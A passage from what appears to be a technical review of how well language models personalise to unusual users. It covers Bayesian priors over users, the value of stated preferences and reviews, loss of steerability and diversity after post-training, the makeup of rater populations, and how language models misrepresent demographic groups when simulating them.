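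Their own method models the population as a mixture of several bell curves, including a very broad one for students unlike any seen so far. After *n* students, the broad curve's weight is at least 20 / (20 + *n*), which is 10 percent after 180 students and about 5 percent after 350. This is a practical version of Cromwell's rule, with a far larger weight than the one in a million used earlier. A single bell curve did equally well on the students used for development, so the mixture itself didn't matter much. But the width was important, because replacing the population model with a single narrow type raised regret by 9 to 30 percent on the three test groups.

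The method checks its prior against earlier students' choices and uses it only while it has predicted them better than learning about each student alone would have. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, the method without this check had 13 percent more regret than learning about each user alone. However, the check averages over past students. If a very unusual student arrives after 200 ordinary ones, the method will still start with a prior suited to the ordinary ones and have only 24 questions in which to correct it.

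The students with quirks fared no worse than the others, but this isn't strong evidence about unusual people. Each student with quirks had two of ten possible ones, such as disliking numbered lists, so about 70 students shared each quirk. The system could also detect quirks only through their effect on which teaching styles a student preferred.

A system that can learn a person's tastes may still need a fair amount of evidence before it is worth using. *TasteRoute* (2026) describes a system that chooses among video generators. Until the personal version had about 10 labelled groups of prompts from the user, it was less accurate than a version that pooled everybody's preferences.

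### How much a statement can tell

Suppose that everyone with a *b* above 1.5 would tell an assistant that they like blunt answers, and nobody else would. On a bell curve, people above 1.5 have an average *b* of 1.94, so that is the best estimate for a user who says this. For a user at *b* = 3, the statement moves the estimate about as far as seven of the noisy signals from the earlier example. Repeating it doesn't change the estimate, which stays 1.06 too low until the user makes a choice that someone with a more moderate taste for bluntness would not, or gives a more exact description, such as "blunter than almost anyone else would want".

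Words can also express preferences that no rater had. A reward model whose raters ignored sources could not learn the preference of the user in the previous section who cared only about sources. That user can ask a language model for sources, and because it learned what a source is in pretraining, it can follow the request without first inferring what kind of person the user is. This works only if the model can and does act on the preference, which the next section examines.

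*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Zervas, 2026) estimates how much a system gains by knowing its user. It compares ways of choosing among answers that several language models have already written. The baseline always uses the model with the highest average score across users. A router that used only the prompt to choose an answer had a predicted win rate of 54 percent against this baseline, and one that also used the user's preferences had 65 percent. A win rate of 50 percent would mean no improvement, so nearly three quarters of the predicted gain came from knowing the user's preferences.

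Stating the user's preferences in the baseline model's prompt worked about as well as the personalised router, and combining the two worked better than either alone. A single model given the user's preferences can apparently adapt about as much as a system that selects from several models' answers. Zervas calculated these win rates from estimated preferences, so they are predictions rather than new judgments from users.

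The personalised router often chose models with lower average benchmark scores. Garbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) similarly find in *Personalized Benchmarking* that overall rankings of language models fail to capture most individual users' preferences. A model's average popularity is therefore a weak guide to what a particular user will like, even when that user's tastes are not extreme.

A person's own writing can partly replace data about other people. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues compared two ways of recommending products and books on six datasets from Amazon and Goodreads. One was collaborative filtering, the traditional method, which learns from patterns in many people's purchases or ratings. The other gave GPT-5 a user's past reviews and descriptions of the items, without further training. To match GPT-5, collaborative filtering needed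 0.8 to 10 million interactions on the Amazon datasets and 0.3 to 1 million on Goodreads.

Those interactions came from all the users, so the result does not mean that one review is as informative as a million clicks by the same person. Collaborative filtering has to learn from data which items appeal to similar people, whereas GPT-5 already had extensive information about products and books and needed only to learn about the user.

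Cruz and colleagues suggest that reviews are so informative because people value an item for its characteristics. A two-star rating shows what a reader thought of one novel, but a comment that the plot was too slow also helps predict what they would think of many others. When the researchers used language models to convert reviews into a list of characteristics and each user's opinion of them, the list predicted choices as well as the original text did. These characteristics play the same role as reward features, except that they come from what people write as well as what they choose.

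Reviews should be particularly useful for a rare user, because collaborative filtering has few similar people to learn from. A review also shows which item the person bought or read, so it is not purely a stated preference. Combining the two kinds of evidence gave better predictions than either alone. An earlier workshop paper, *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026), also got its best results from combinations.

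### What people leave unsaid

People often judge by criteria they can't fully put into words. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. The experts filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and their reasons for particular scores. The researchers then edited a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to score proposals as each expert would.

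Adding an expert's stated criteria to the background information made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts. It made no difference for one and helped one by 2 points. On average, accuracy fell by about 3 points, and the largest drop was 13 points. Adding the experts' reasons as well lowered accuracy by an average of 5 points compared with the background information alone.

Lin and colleagues suggest that much of the experts' knowledge is tacit. The experts also wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals, so some of the criteria may be rationalisations. But the experiment doesn't cleanly separate what the experts could express from what the model could absorb. The researchers inserted the criteria by editing the model's weights with a technique designed for facts. A larger model given the same criteria in its prompt might have used them better. In a separate test,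 putting a few of an expert's scored proposals in the prompt raised accuracy for all nine experts, from an average of 16 percent to 27 percent. For judgements like these, examples seem to be safer evidence than written criteria.

The objection is weaker for simpler preferences. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do. Someone may know that they want blunt answers but be unable to explain why one business idea seems more innovative than another.

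People also leave out preferences they could easily state. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could discover such preferences by asking. Simulated users had up to three hidden preferences and answered truthfully, but volunteered little. The models succeeded between 32 and 98 percent of the time, depending on the task, the topic and the number of preferences. The models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, and included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

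In one conversation, a user who avoided spicy food asked about restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5 first asked about regions of India, local dishes and festivals, and asked about dietary restrictions only in its fifth. Both models found the preference because diet is an obvious thing to ask about. A model's prior affects which questions it asks, so a user with a less common concern may never be asked the question that would reveal it.

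Models can also read too much into what people say. Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026) reports a study of 550 real conversations and about 19,000 human judgements. The facts that models extracted about users were unreliable, and the models treated two to three times too many of them as relevant to a given question. Language models acting as judges rated the personalised answers highly, but people rated them no higher than generic ones.

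This seems to conflict with the gains Zervas predicts. But Zervas's system starts with preferences about answers, while a model with only old conversations has to find those preferences among facts about jobs and hobbies. The human ratings are also a more direct test than predicted win rates. They suggest that personalisation based on whatever a user happened to mention may bring little benefit.

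A model could instead put its guesses into words and let the user correct them. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), participants edited preference profiles a method had inferred for them, and their edits made its predictions more accurate. If a user's choices had left the model's estimate too close to the average, the user could see the mistake and fix it in one step instead of making dozens more choices.

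### Results for unusual users

Most of these results are averages over users. Arcanjo and colleagues, for example, average over 100 test users per dataset. If a trait follows a bell curve, only about five of 100 users are more than two standard deviations from the mean. A method could lower accuracy by 52 points for those five, raise it by 8 points for everyone else, and still show an average gain of 5 points.

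When researchers break down their results, the differences can be large. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a test of personalised conversations, results varied about six times as much with users' feedback disposition as between work and everyday tasks. Puech and colleagues compared student profiles and found that some benefited more than others from what the system had learned about earlier students. They warn that an average gain does not mean an improvement for every profile. Neither comparison sorts users by how far they are from the population average.

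Lin and colleagues come closest, because they report results for each expert and compare them with the model's original behaviour. Before any adaptation, the model matched 34 percent of one expert's scores but only 2 percent of another's. These figures show how far each expert is from the model's default judgement, which may differ from how far they are from other experts. Nine people are also too few to establish a general pattern.

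For two of the experts furthest from the default, training an adapter on the expert's scores raised accuracy much more than putting examples in the prompt. For one, accuracy rose from 2 percent to only 11 percent with examples, the lowest of the nine, and to 29 percent with an adapter. For the other, it rose from 9 percent to 30 percent with examples and to 46 percent with an adapter, the highest that any adapter reached. For the expert closest to the default, an adapter made almost no difference, and examples worked better.

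## How post-training toward one set of values weakens adaptation to others

Some experts in the last section were much further from the model's default judgement than others. Post-training strongly influences that default by making the answers that raters or developers favour more likely. It can also make a model worse at departing from its default. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) name both effects in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. In default collapse, the model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any. In steerability loss, the model becomes less able to take up another perspective when a user asks for it.

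A narrow default and a loss of steerability can each occur without the other. An assistant that suggests recipes with meat until the user mentions being vegan has a narrow default but is fully steerable. An assistant that gave blunt and gentle answers equally often, whatever the user asked for, would have a broad default and no steerability. Unusual users depend mainly on steerability, since a default that suits most people is unlikely to suit them.

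### How a slight majority becomes near certainty

Reward training usually balances two aims. The model should write answers that earn a high reward *r*, and it should stay close to the base model from which this stage of training started. Developers therefore maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where π is the trained model's distribution over answers and π_base is the base model's. A larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the base model. For a prompt *x*, the best possible policy gives an answer *y* the probability

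π(*y* | *x*) = π_base(*y* | *x*) × e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, with the base model's probability as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the likelihood.

Suppose 51 percent of raters prefer a gentle answer and 49 percent prefer a blunt one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is ln(51/49), or 0.04. If the base model gives both answers equally often, the trained model's odds of giving the gentle one are e^(0.04β). The table also shows what happens when a user asks for bluntness, assuming the base model would then be blunt 99 percent of the time and the reward gap stays the same.

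| β | Gentle answer, no request | Blunt answer, on request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 99% |
| 100 | 98% | 64% |
| 200 | 99.97% | 3% |

At β = 100, the default has almost completely collapsed, but the model still follows most requests for bluntness. At β = 200, it ignores nearly all of them. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) give 0.001 as an example of a low penalty weight, which corresponds to a β of 1,000. They point out that this kind of collapse is the correct solution to the objective, so a better optimisation algorithm would not prevent it.

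Equal rewards don't help a minority view either. If the base model gives the blunt answer 1 percent of the time and raters are evenly split, the formula leaves it at 1 percent for every β. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) shows that even at β = 1, the trained model matches the raters' proportions only if the base model has no preference between the answers. Base models usually have one. When Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the model typically gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, perhaps because longer answers are less probable. Their alternative, which replaces most of the penalty with a bonus for varied answers, reduced the divergence between the model's choices and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57.

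The last column of the table depends on an assumption that the formula doesn't justify. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so rewarding gentle answers to neutral prompts doesn't determine how the model answers prompts that request bluntness. Whether the training carries over to those prompts depends on how the network generalises.

### Training a model toward one side of a value

Dierking and colleagues tested this with CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. The questions cover six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's research on national cultures:

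- accepting hierarchy or preferring equal standing
- individual autonomy or loyalty to the group
- predictability or tolerance of uncertainty
- achievement or care and quality of life
- long-term or short-term orientation
- indulgence or restraint

The researchers trained one copy of each model toward each side of every dimension, for twelve runs per model. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a given answer, on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. They also trained Llama-3.1 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimization (DPO), which pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. They excluded from training all questions about work and family, and a third of the questions on other topics.

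After training, each model answered the held-out questions with no instruction, and again with an instruction to always follow one side of the dimension. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching answer for both sides, which random guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. In a separate recognition test, the model read a description of one side and had to identify the matching answer. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1 with supervised fine-tuning, including a later stage of training on recognition questions.

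| Held-out questions | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained side chosen by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Both sides recognised | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Steerability had already fallen to 27 percent after 48 of at least 1,300 training steps. It ended at about 1 percent on work and family questions too, although the model had never trained on those topics. The model had evidently learned a general preference for one side of the value and applied it even when prompted to take the opposite side.

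The DPO runs show that a model can lose its balanced default but remain steerable. The default collapsed almost completely at every β, but steerability stayed above 80 percent at β = 0.5 and fell below 25 percent at β = 20. This is consistent with the worked example, which suggests that the default collapses under weaker pressure than it takes to override a request.

In the reinforcement learning runs, the share of questions on which Llama-3.1 chose the trained side by default rose from 52 percent at β = 5 to 92 percent at β = 1,000. Dierking and colleagues also varied how far the simulated raters agreed. Having a quarter of the preference labels favour the other side had practically no effect on the model's default. The share still reached 93 percent at the highest β, because the reward model had learned to score the majority's side higher on almost every question. With a 55 to 45 split,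 it reached 70 percent.

Models lost much less steerability when they answered in their own words. A language model judged these answers on a scale where 4 is balanced and 7 fully matches the requested side. When the fine-tuned Llama models were told to take the side opposite to the trained one, their average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so they still leaned the way the prompt asked. Reinforcement learning also made written answers less steerable, but the loss grew with longer training, not with higher β. At the end of training, the average over both instructions was 4.31 at β = 10 and 5.38 at β = 1,000, so a weak reward signal does not guarantee that a model stays steerable.

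### Failing to recognise a view or declining to express it

A model may fail to follow a request because it can't tell which answer fits, or it may be able to tell and still choose another. The recognition test separates these cases by describing the same side and showing the same two answers without instructing the model to adopt the view. Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. On a smaller set, the models recognised the right answers but didn't give them when instructed to adopt the view.

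Dierking and colleagues then took the Llama models that had lost their steerability and trained them only on recognition questions. As the table shows, steerability returned to slightly above its original level, while the models mostly kept their trained default. Written answers also recovered, averaging 6.63 in both directions. That average counts only valid answers, and one of the twelve models produced few. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so the researchers caution that some of the improvement may come from practice on a closely related task. They don't claim that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability.

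The models probably still knew what the opposing view was, since guessing on the recognition test would have scored about 25 percent and they scored 11. A habit of picking the trained side's answer from any pair, whatever the prompt asked, would explain both the below-chance score and why the same models could still argue for the opposing side when there were no answers to pick from. In that case, recognition training may have worked by making the models respond to the instruction again.

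A smaller experiment also suggests that recognition can improve while steerability declines. The researchers used questions from Pew surveys to train models toward the majority positions of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46 to 31 percent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent. Training on recognition questions then raised steerability to 66 percent.

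Companies' post-training combines many objectives and values, and presumably gives the model a lot of practice at following instructions, whereas these runs pushed a model toward one side of one value with nothing to counteract the push. Dierking and colleagues designed the experiment to isolate the effect of that pressure, and they say it isn't meant to characterise deployed models. The fall from 88 percent to 0.9 percent therefore doesn't estimate what a commercial assistant has lost.

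### What released models lose

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, compared released models before and after their developers post-trained them. They describe in-context steerability in Bayesian terms, as the ability to hold a prior over many possible sources of data and use the examples in a prompt to form a well-calibrated posterior. To measure it, they collected more than 90 tasks, many consisting of one person's survey answers, ratings or choices. Each model read a task description and some examples, then predicted the next answer.

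In 76 comparisons of accuracy between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned version was significantly worse in 35 and better in only 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting a person's preferences between chatbot answers, which is close to what post-training optimises. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, using the same procedure, instruction tuning improved accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and reduced it in 2. Instruction tuning had therefore made the models worse at using examples to learn something that varies from person to person, but not at using examples in general.

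Much of the harm came from overconfidence. On the World Values Survey, with up to 21 of a person's earlier answers in the prompt, the pretrained Gemma predicted 42.1 percent of answers correctly and the instruction-tuned version 40.4 percent. But the log loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, so the typical probability given to the person's actual answer fell from about 22 percent to under 2 percent. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 1.5 to 22 percentage points. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create very strong priors that are hard to override with examples, though they leave the cause to later work.

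*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces how defaults narrow by measuring how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ in meaning at each stage of post-training for Olmo 3, a model family with public training data. The reasoning version lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning, when it learned from text written by only two other models. On PRISM prompts, on which people can reasonably disagree, the loss was 78 percent. Versions that skipped this stage and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent of their diversity on average.

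In Olmo's case, imitating a narrow set of examples reduced the variety of the model's default answers more than reward training did. The reward formula explains one way this can happen, but it may not be the main one in practice. Some of the lost answers were wrong, so not all of the loss was harmful. The study measured variety rather than steerability, so it doesn't show whether the model could still express the missing views on request.

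### Training for more than one view

Sorensen and colleagues also developed Spectrum Tuning, a form of meta-training meant to keep models steerable. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by examples in random order, and the loss is computed only on the answers. A fifth of the sequences omit the description, so the model also has to learn from examples alone.

On tasks from sources not used in training, the tuned models had lower log loss than the pretrained ones in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy improved in 3 comparisons, got worse in 2 and showed no significant difference in 10. Mostly, the method preserved the pretrained model's steerability and made its probabilities more reliable. The tuned models had about the same general ability as the pretrained ones and usually less than the instruction-tuned ones, so a developer would still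 need a way to combine the two kinds of training.

The method normally starts from a pretrained model, which avoids the effects of instruction tuning instead of reversing them. In one variant, the researchers started from instruction-tuned models. Relative to an average multiple-choice loss of 1 for the standard method, these models had a loss of 2.62 before the training and 1.08 after it, while the pretrained models had a loss of 1.19 without it. Further training can apparently restore most of what instruction tuning removes.

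Other methods target a model's default behavior. Distributional alignment means matching the model's answers to a chosen distribution, such as the opinions of a population. Sorensen and colleagues report that instruction tuning made this match worse in 20 of 21 comparisons, while Spectrum Tuning improved on the pretrained models in 10 and did worse in 1.

With stance-distribution matching, which Dierking and colleagues propose, the developer chooses how often each view should appear and still trains the model for reward. If *p* is the mix of views in the model's answers and *q* is the target mix, the method subtracts a second penalty, (1/η) × KL(*p* ‖ *q*), from the usual objective. In the best solution, the share of each view *s* is proportional to

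*p*_R(*s*)^(1 − α) × *q*(*s*)^α, where α = β / (β + η)

and *p*_R is the mix that reward training alone would produce. The method changes only how often each view appears, so the answers within each view stay as reward training would have them. In the example of the 51 percent majority, reward training at β = 100 made the model gentle 98 percent of the time. Adding an equal target with η = 1 brings this down to 51 percent, and it stays there however large β becomes.

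A language model rates where each answer falls between the two sides of a value, and training compares the overall mix with the target. In two trial runs, a reward pushed the model being trained toward one side of one value while the target applied to a different value. In one run, the share of default choices on the rewarded side rose from 43 to 97 percent, while the divergence from the target on the other value fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, the divergence fell only from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because many questions involved both values.

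The method pools answers to different questions, so a model could meet the target by being one-sided on every question, as long as the sides balance overall. Dierking and colleagues have not yet tested whether the method preserves steerability. Someone who always wants blunt answers would gain little from a model that is blunt half the time if it couldn't also be blunt on request.

These methods can help widely only if what a model learns on some questions carries over to others. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on the proportions of Americans who chose each answer in opinion surveys. On new questions, training reduced the average distance between the model's answers and the public's from 0.22 to 0.13. Making the original model less confident by the same amount on every question reduced the distance to 0.17, so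 overconfidence seems to account for around half of the problem here too.

Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time, such as religion or the environment, and tested it on seven others. Alignment improved for all but one pair of topics. The gains were largest where opinions are plausibly related, for example from politics to trust in institutions. Training on the surveys also lowered the model's scores on a test of general knowledge. Training on answers from the game show *Family Feud* raised those scores, but the model then cut off about a third of its stories early and told jokes without punchlines.

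### Hard to reach but not absent

The reward formula multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a positive number, so an answer that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. Evidence can therefore still move the model toward that answer, which it could not do if the answer were outside the prior's support.

The extra evidence needn't be large. Suppose reward training changes a model's prior over users the same way it changes the model's answers. In the running example, β = 100 would then make blunt users 55 times less likely relative to everyone else. Each choice by a blunt user raises the log odds that the user is blunt by 0.83 on average, so the user would need about five more choices to make up the difference. At β = 1,000, the user would need about 48 more.

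This calculation assumes that post-training changes only the prior and that the model still weighs evidence properly. The experiments give reason to doubt that. Dierking and colleagues stated in their prompts that the requested principle overrode every other consideration, and the models still chose the opposite answer. Instruction-tuned Gemma remained badly overconfident even with many of a person's earlier answers to learn from. If a model has become less responsive to evidence as well as more biased toward its default, the user may have no practical way to correct it, even though the user's view was common in pretraining.

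To the user, such a model looks the same as one that never learned the view. A developer can tell the difference by giving the same examples to the pretrained model, or by checking whether brief training on a related task brings the view back. Outsiders often can't run the first test because many companies don't release their pretrained models.

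## Who the training users are and whom they leave out

Whether a user is rare, extreme or absent depends on who was in the training population. In the small experiments, the researchers invented that population, so they knew exactly who was in it. For language models, good records exist only of a few public datasets and some simulated users. The evidence about everyone else is indirect and comes mostly from prompting trained models to answer as members of particular groups would.

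### The people who rate answers

Several personalisation methods use PRISM, an unusually well documented collection of real choices, as a test. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers and linked each rating to an anonymous ID and a detailed profile (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants first answered a survey about their background, described their values, and wrote a few sentences on how they wanted an AI system to behave. They then wrote their own prompts, rated answers from up to four models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest.

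According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses these data, the participants came from 75 countries and included samples of 300 from the United Kingdom and 300 from the United States, which matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. If the other 900 of the 1,500 participants came in equal numbers from all 75 countries, there would be 12 from each. A taste shared by 1 percent of Americans would very probably occur among 300 of them, but a taste shared by 1 percent of a country's people has an 89 percent chance of being absent from a group of 12. These small groups matter mainly for tastes concentrated in one place, because if 1 percent of people everywhere shared a taste, about 15 of the 1,500 participants would have it.

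A sample that matches the census on age, gender and ethnicity may still include too many or too few people who want blunt answers. Everyone in PRISM speaks English, does paid tasks online and was willing to talk to a chatbot. People who avoid chatbots supplied no ratings, but a model may still learn their preferences if some raters share them.

A preference dataset can include varied raters and still miss their preferences if the answers they compare are all alike. If a rater wants blunt answers but every pair contains two gentle ones, the rater will choose on some other basis, such as length, and the dataset won't record the preference for bluntness. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces Meta's Community Alignment dataset, shows that existing ways of collecting preferences cannot teach a model certain preferences. The researchers designed their own data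 collection to address this problem. They consider the ability to represent varied preferences a necessary step, though they don't recommend that models ultimately follow every preference.

Outsiders can't do the same arithmetic for a commercial model because the leading laboratories generally don't publish how many people rated answers for their current models, where those people live, what instructions they followed or how often they disagreed. One reason may be that laboratories treat preference data as a competitive advantage, as Lambert's textbook notes. If a model had 3,000 raters drawn at random from its users, about four would want answers at least as blunt as the user at *b* = 3 does. But professional raters are not a random sample of users, and instructions to reward particular qualities could hide even those four people's preference for bluntness.

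### Users written by a language model

Because raters were scarce, Singh and colleagues used language models to simulate users. They created 1.378 million examples, including those reserved for testing, across three tasks: reviews of films and books in different styles, explanations for people with different educational backgrounds, and everyday advice for 1,500 personas.

Each persona for the advice task started from one of 50 combinations of age, gender and region, with 30 personas for each combination. GPT-4o wrote the questions, including some that anyone might ask and others related to one trait, such as an older person's question about retirement. Several language models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o judged which of two answers a persona would prefer. It judged every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if the choice changed.

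The researchers found that the data had to be both diverse and consistent. When they sampled ten answers to the same question from one small model, the answers had an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical in meaning, so personas could hardly disagree about them. Asking the model to list several viewpoints and then write an answer for each reduced the similarity to 0.78. Using several models as well reduced it to 0.71.

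GPT-4o didn't always choose consistently for the same persona, because a short description leaves out most preferences. If the description didn't mention food, GPT-4o might choose vegan cakes for that persona in one pair and a steakhouse in another. In such cases, the researchers had GPT-4o pick an answer at random and add a sentence to the description justifying it. Before this step, GPT-4o's choices for a persona were about as predictable as a 66 to 34 split. Afterwards, they were about as predictable as a 97 to 3 split, so a few choices could help predict the next one.

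The researchers also measured how often users disagreed with each other and regenerated the data if they disagreed too much, so that the model could apply what it learned from one user to others. But this check could also remove a user who disagrees with nearly everybody, whose data would most help a model learn about unusual people.

The table shows how often each method beat the original small Llama model on the advice task, with GPT-4o judging on behalf of simulated users who were not in the training data.

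| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original model with the user's choices in the prompt | 63.2% |
| Preference training without personalisation | 72.4% |
| Singh and colleagues' method | 82.6% |
| The same method, but describing the user before answering | 90.3% |
| Original model given the persona's true description | 90.9% |

The best version had at most eight choices to learn from and did almost as well as a model that received the full description. In the review task, the researchers tested new combinations of familiar tastes, such as a user who wanted reviews to be both short and negative. The win rate was 84.6 percent for these users, compared with 92.3 percent for users of the kinds in training.

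### The real people in the test

The 70 percent win rate that Singh and colleagues report with real users comes from 50 participants recruited through the research platform Prolific and split evenly between genders and continents. On each of nine questions, participants chose between two answers. On eleven more, they compared a personalised answer with an unpersonalised one. The personalised model won 68 percent of comparisons with the original model and 72 percent with a model trained to imitate preferred answers.

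These figures probably overstate the benefit of personalisation. Neither comparison model had gone through the same preference training without personal data, and with simulated users, a model given only that training beat the original 72 percent of the time. Some of the gain with real people may therefore have come from answers that nearly everyone likes better. The researchers did make the competing answers similar in length, formatting and number of viewpoints, which rules out some simpler explanations.

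Fifty participants are also too few to show how the method works for unusual people. If bluntness follows a bell curve, there is about a 7 percent chance that a group this size includes anyone at *b* = 3 or beyond. Even if it did, losing all eleven of that person's comparisons would lower a model's overall win rate by at most 2 points.

The questions were about topics such as podcasts and weekend plans. Singh and colleagues deliberately left out questions about values because they thought amplifying a bias there could do more harm. But they also tested their method on PRISM, which contains many such questions, and it predicted 82.8 percent of held-out choices, compared with 61.7 percent for preference training without personalisation. Other personalised methods have predicted only about 60 to 65 percent of new users' choices on PRISM. Singh and colleagues describe their PRISM test in only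 a few sentences, so it is hard to tell whether their method is that much better or their test was easier.

### Whether simulated users can hold values the simulator lacks

Singh and colleagues argue that their random choices keep simulated users from holding only the values that the simulating model associates with people like them. Random choices can produce any pattern of preferences, including ones the model does not associate with such people. One of their personas is a 53-year-old travel writer who loves spontaneous adventures, cares about long-term financial security and is curious about living in a van.

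The argument works for combinations of preferences but not for new considerations. Twenty pairs of answers allow about a million patterns of choices, but language models wrote all the answers. If none of the answers cites a source, no pattern can show a preference for sources. Real raters choosing between those answers couldn't show that preference either, but in PRISM they could at least write their own prompts and describe what they wanted in their own words.

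GPT-4o chose at random only when the description did not seem to settle the choice. Otherwise it relied on its own idea of what such a person would want. One of the researchers' examples suggests that a cooking video suits a younger person and a recipe book an older one. If GPT-4o consistently made that assumption, the data would contain few older personas who preferred videos, and a model trained on that data would need extra evidence to recognise a real older person who did.

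### Speaking for a group

A simulator's representation of what a group wants comes from its training. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested the accuracy of such representations in three leading language models, using ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models answered as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values.

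The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer, even though the models had extra information. A model can easily do worse than the average by exaggerating how much a group differs from it. Suppose a group's true answer is *d* points above the survey average, and a model with the right overall average places the group *m* points above it. The model does better than the average only if *m* is between 0 and 2*d*. If the group is really 5 points above average, a guess of 12 points above is off by 7 points, while the average is off by only 5.

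*Population Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar result. A baseline that ignored demographic information matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of 164 combinations of test conditions. Many of the models had looked accurate because most groups' answers were close to the average, not because the models predicted how the groups differed.

Ratto also found larger errors for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Training that favours the majority could help explain this, but group size can't be the only cause. Smith's report for the Pew Research Center, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), found that synthetic surveys were especially error-prone for Black adults and for Republicans, who are a large group in the United States. How much a group writes online, how others write about it and what post-training rewards may all matter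 more than its size.

The errors go in different directions, so no single correction would fix them. Another chapter of the Pew report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), found that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between groups and to give some answers almost universally. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models made groups, especially religious and ethnic ones, look too similar. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or even reversed differences in attitudes. In Ratto's tests, models exaggerated differences on some topics and understated them on others, and different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

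A model may also make very little use of information about the group it is supposed to represent. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that replacing a persona's entire demographic identity moved the model's answers by less than 2 percent of the size of their error. These changes did not reliably bring the answers closer to the new group's real ones.

*DOCKET* (2026) tested models on public comments about proposed US regulations. Unlike survey respondents, who are given questions, commenters decide for themselves what to raise. Real commenters concentrated on a few provisions, while the models spread their comments almost evenly across the provisions. Telling a model which group to speak for made little difference, because it could not predict what that group would raise. The models' comments agreed most with those from government and industry, which use the same formal language.

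### People who differ from their group

Many people hold views that are unusual for their group. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) found that 44.5 percent of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. The paper calls a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely, as with a liberal who supports higher military spending.

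To test how well models handle such personas, the researchers chose 60 stances on politics, race and gender on which American groups differ most. They asked seven models to write statements as someone with a given stance, and sometimes the prompt named the person's group too. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the stance, and its judgements closely matched human raters'. The table shows how often the statements supported the stance.

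| Topic | No group named | Group that often holds the stance | Group that seldom holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

On average, the models were 9.7 points less steerable toward incongruous personas than toward congruous ones. They could usually express the same stances when the prompt didn't name a group, so they had learned those views. In Bayesian terms, a person's group is evidence about a view they haven't stated, but it should have no weight once they have stated it. The models still gave it weight, so a user who says what they want may instead get what people like them usually want.

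Liu and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback were more steerable than those that had only learned to imitate examples, at 90.3 percent compared with 81.1. This does not necessarily contradict the losses of steerability that Dierking and colleagues and Sorensen and colleagues found, because Liu and colleagues compared post-trained models with each other, not with pretrained ones. The more steerable models also portrayed each persona more narrowly, with up to 58 percent less variety in the meaning of their statements.

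All seven models date from 2023, and there seems to be no direct replication with current models. A newer model may well handle a description with only two parts. More recent studies of groups show that demographic labels still cause errors, but they don't test whether a label overrides a view stated in the prompt.

### Text that language models have rewritten

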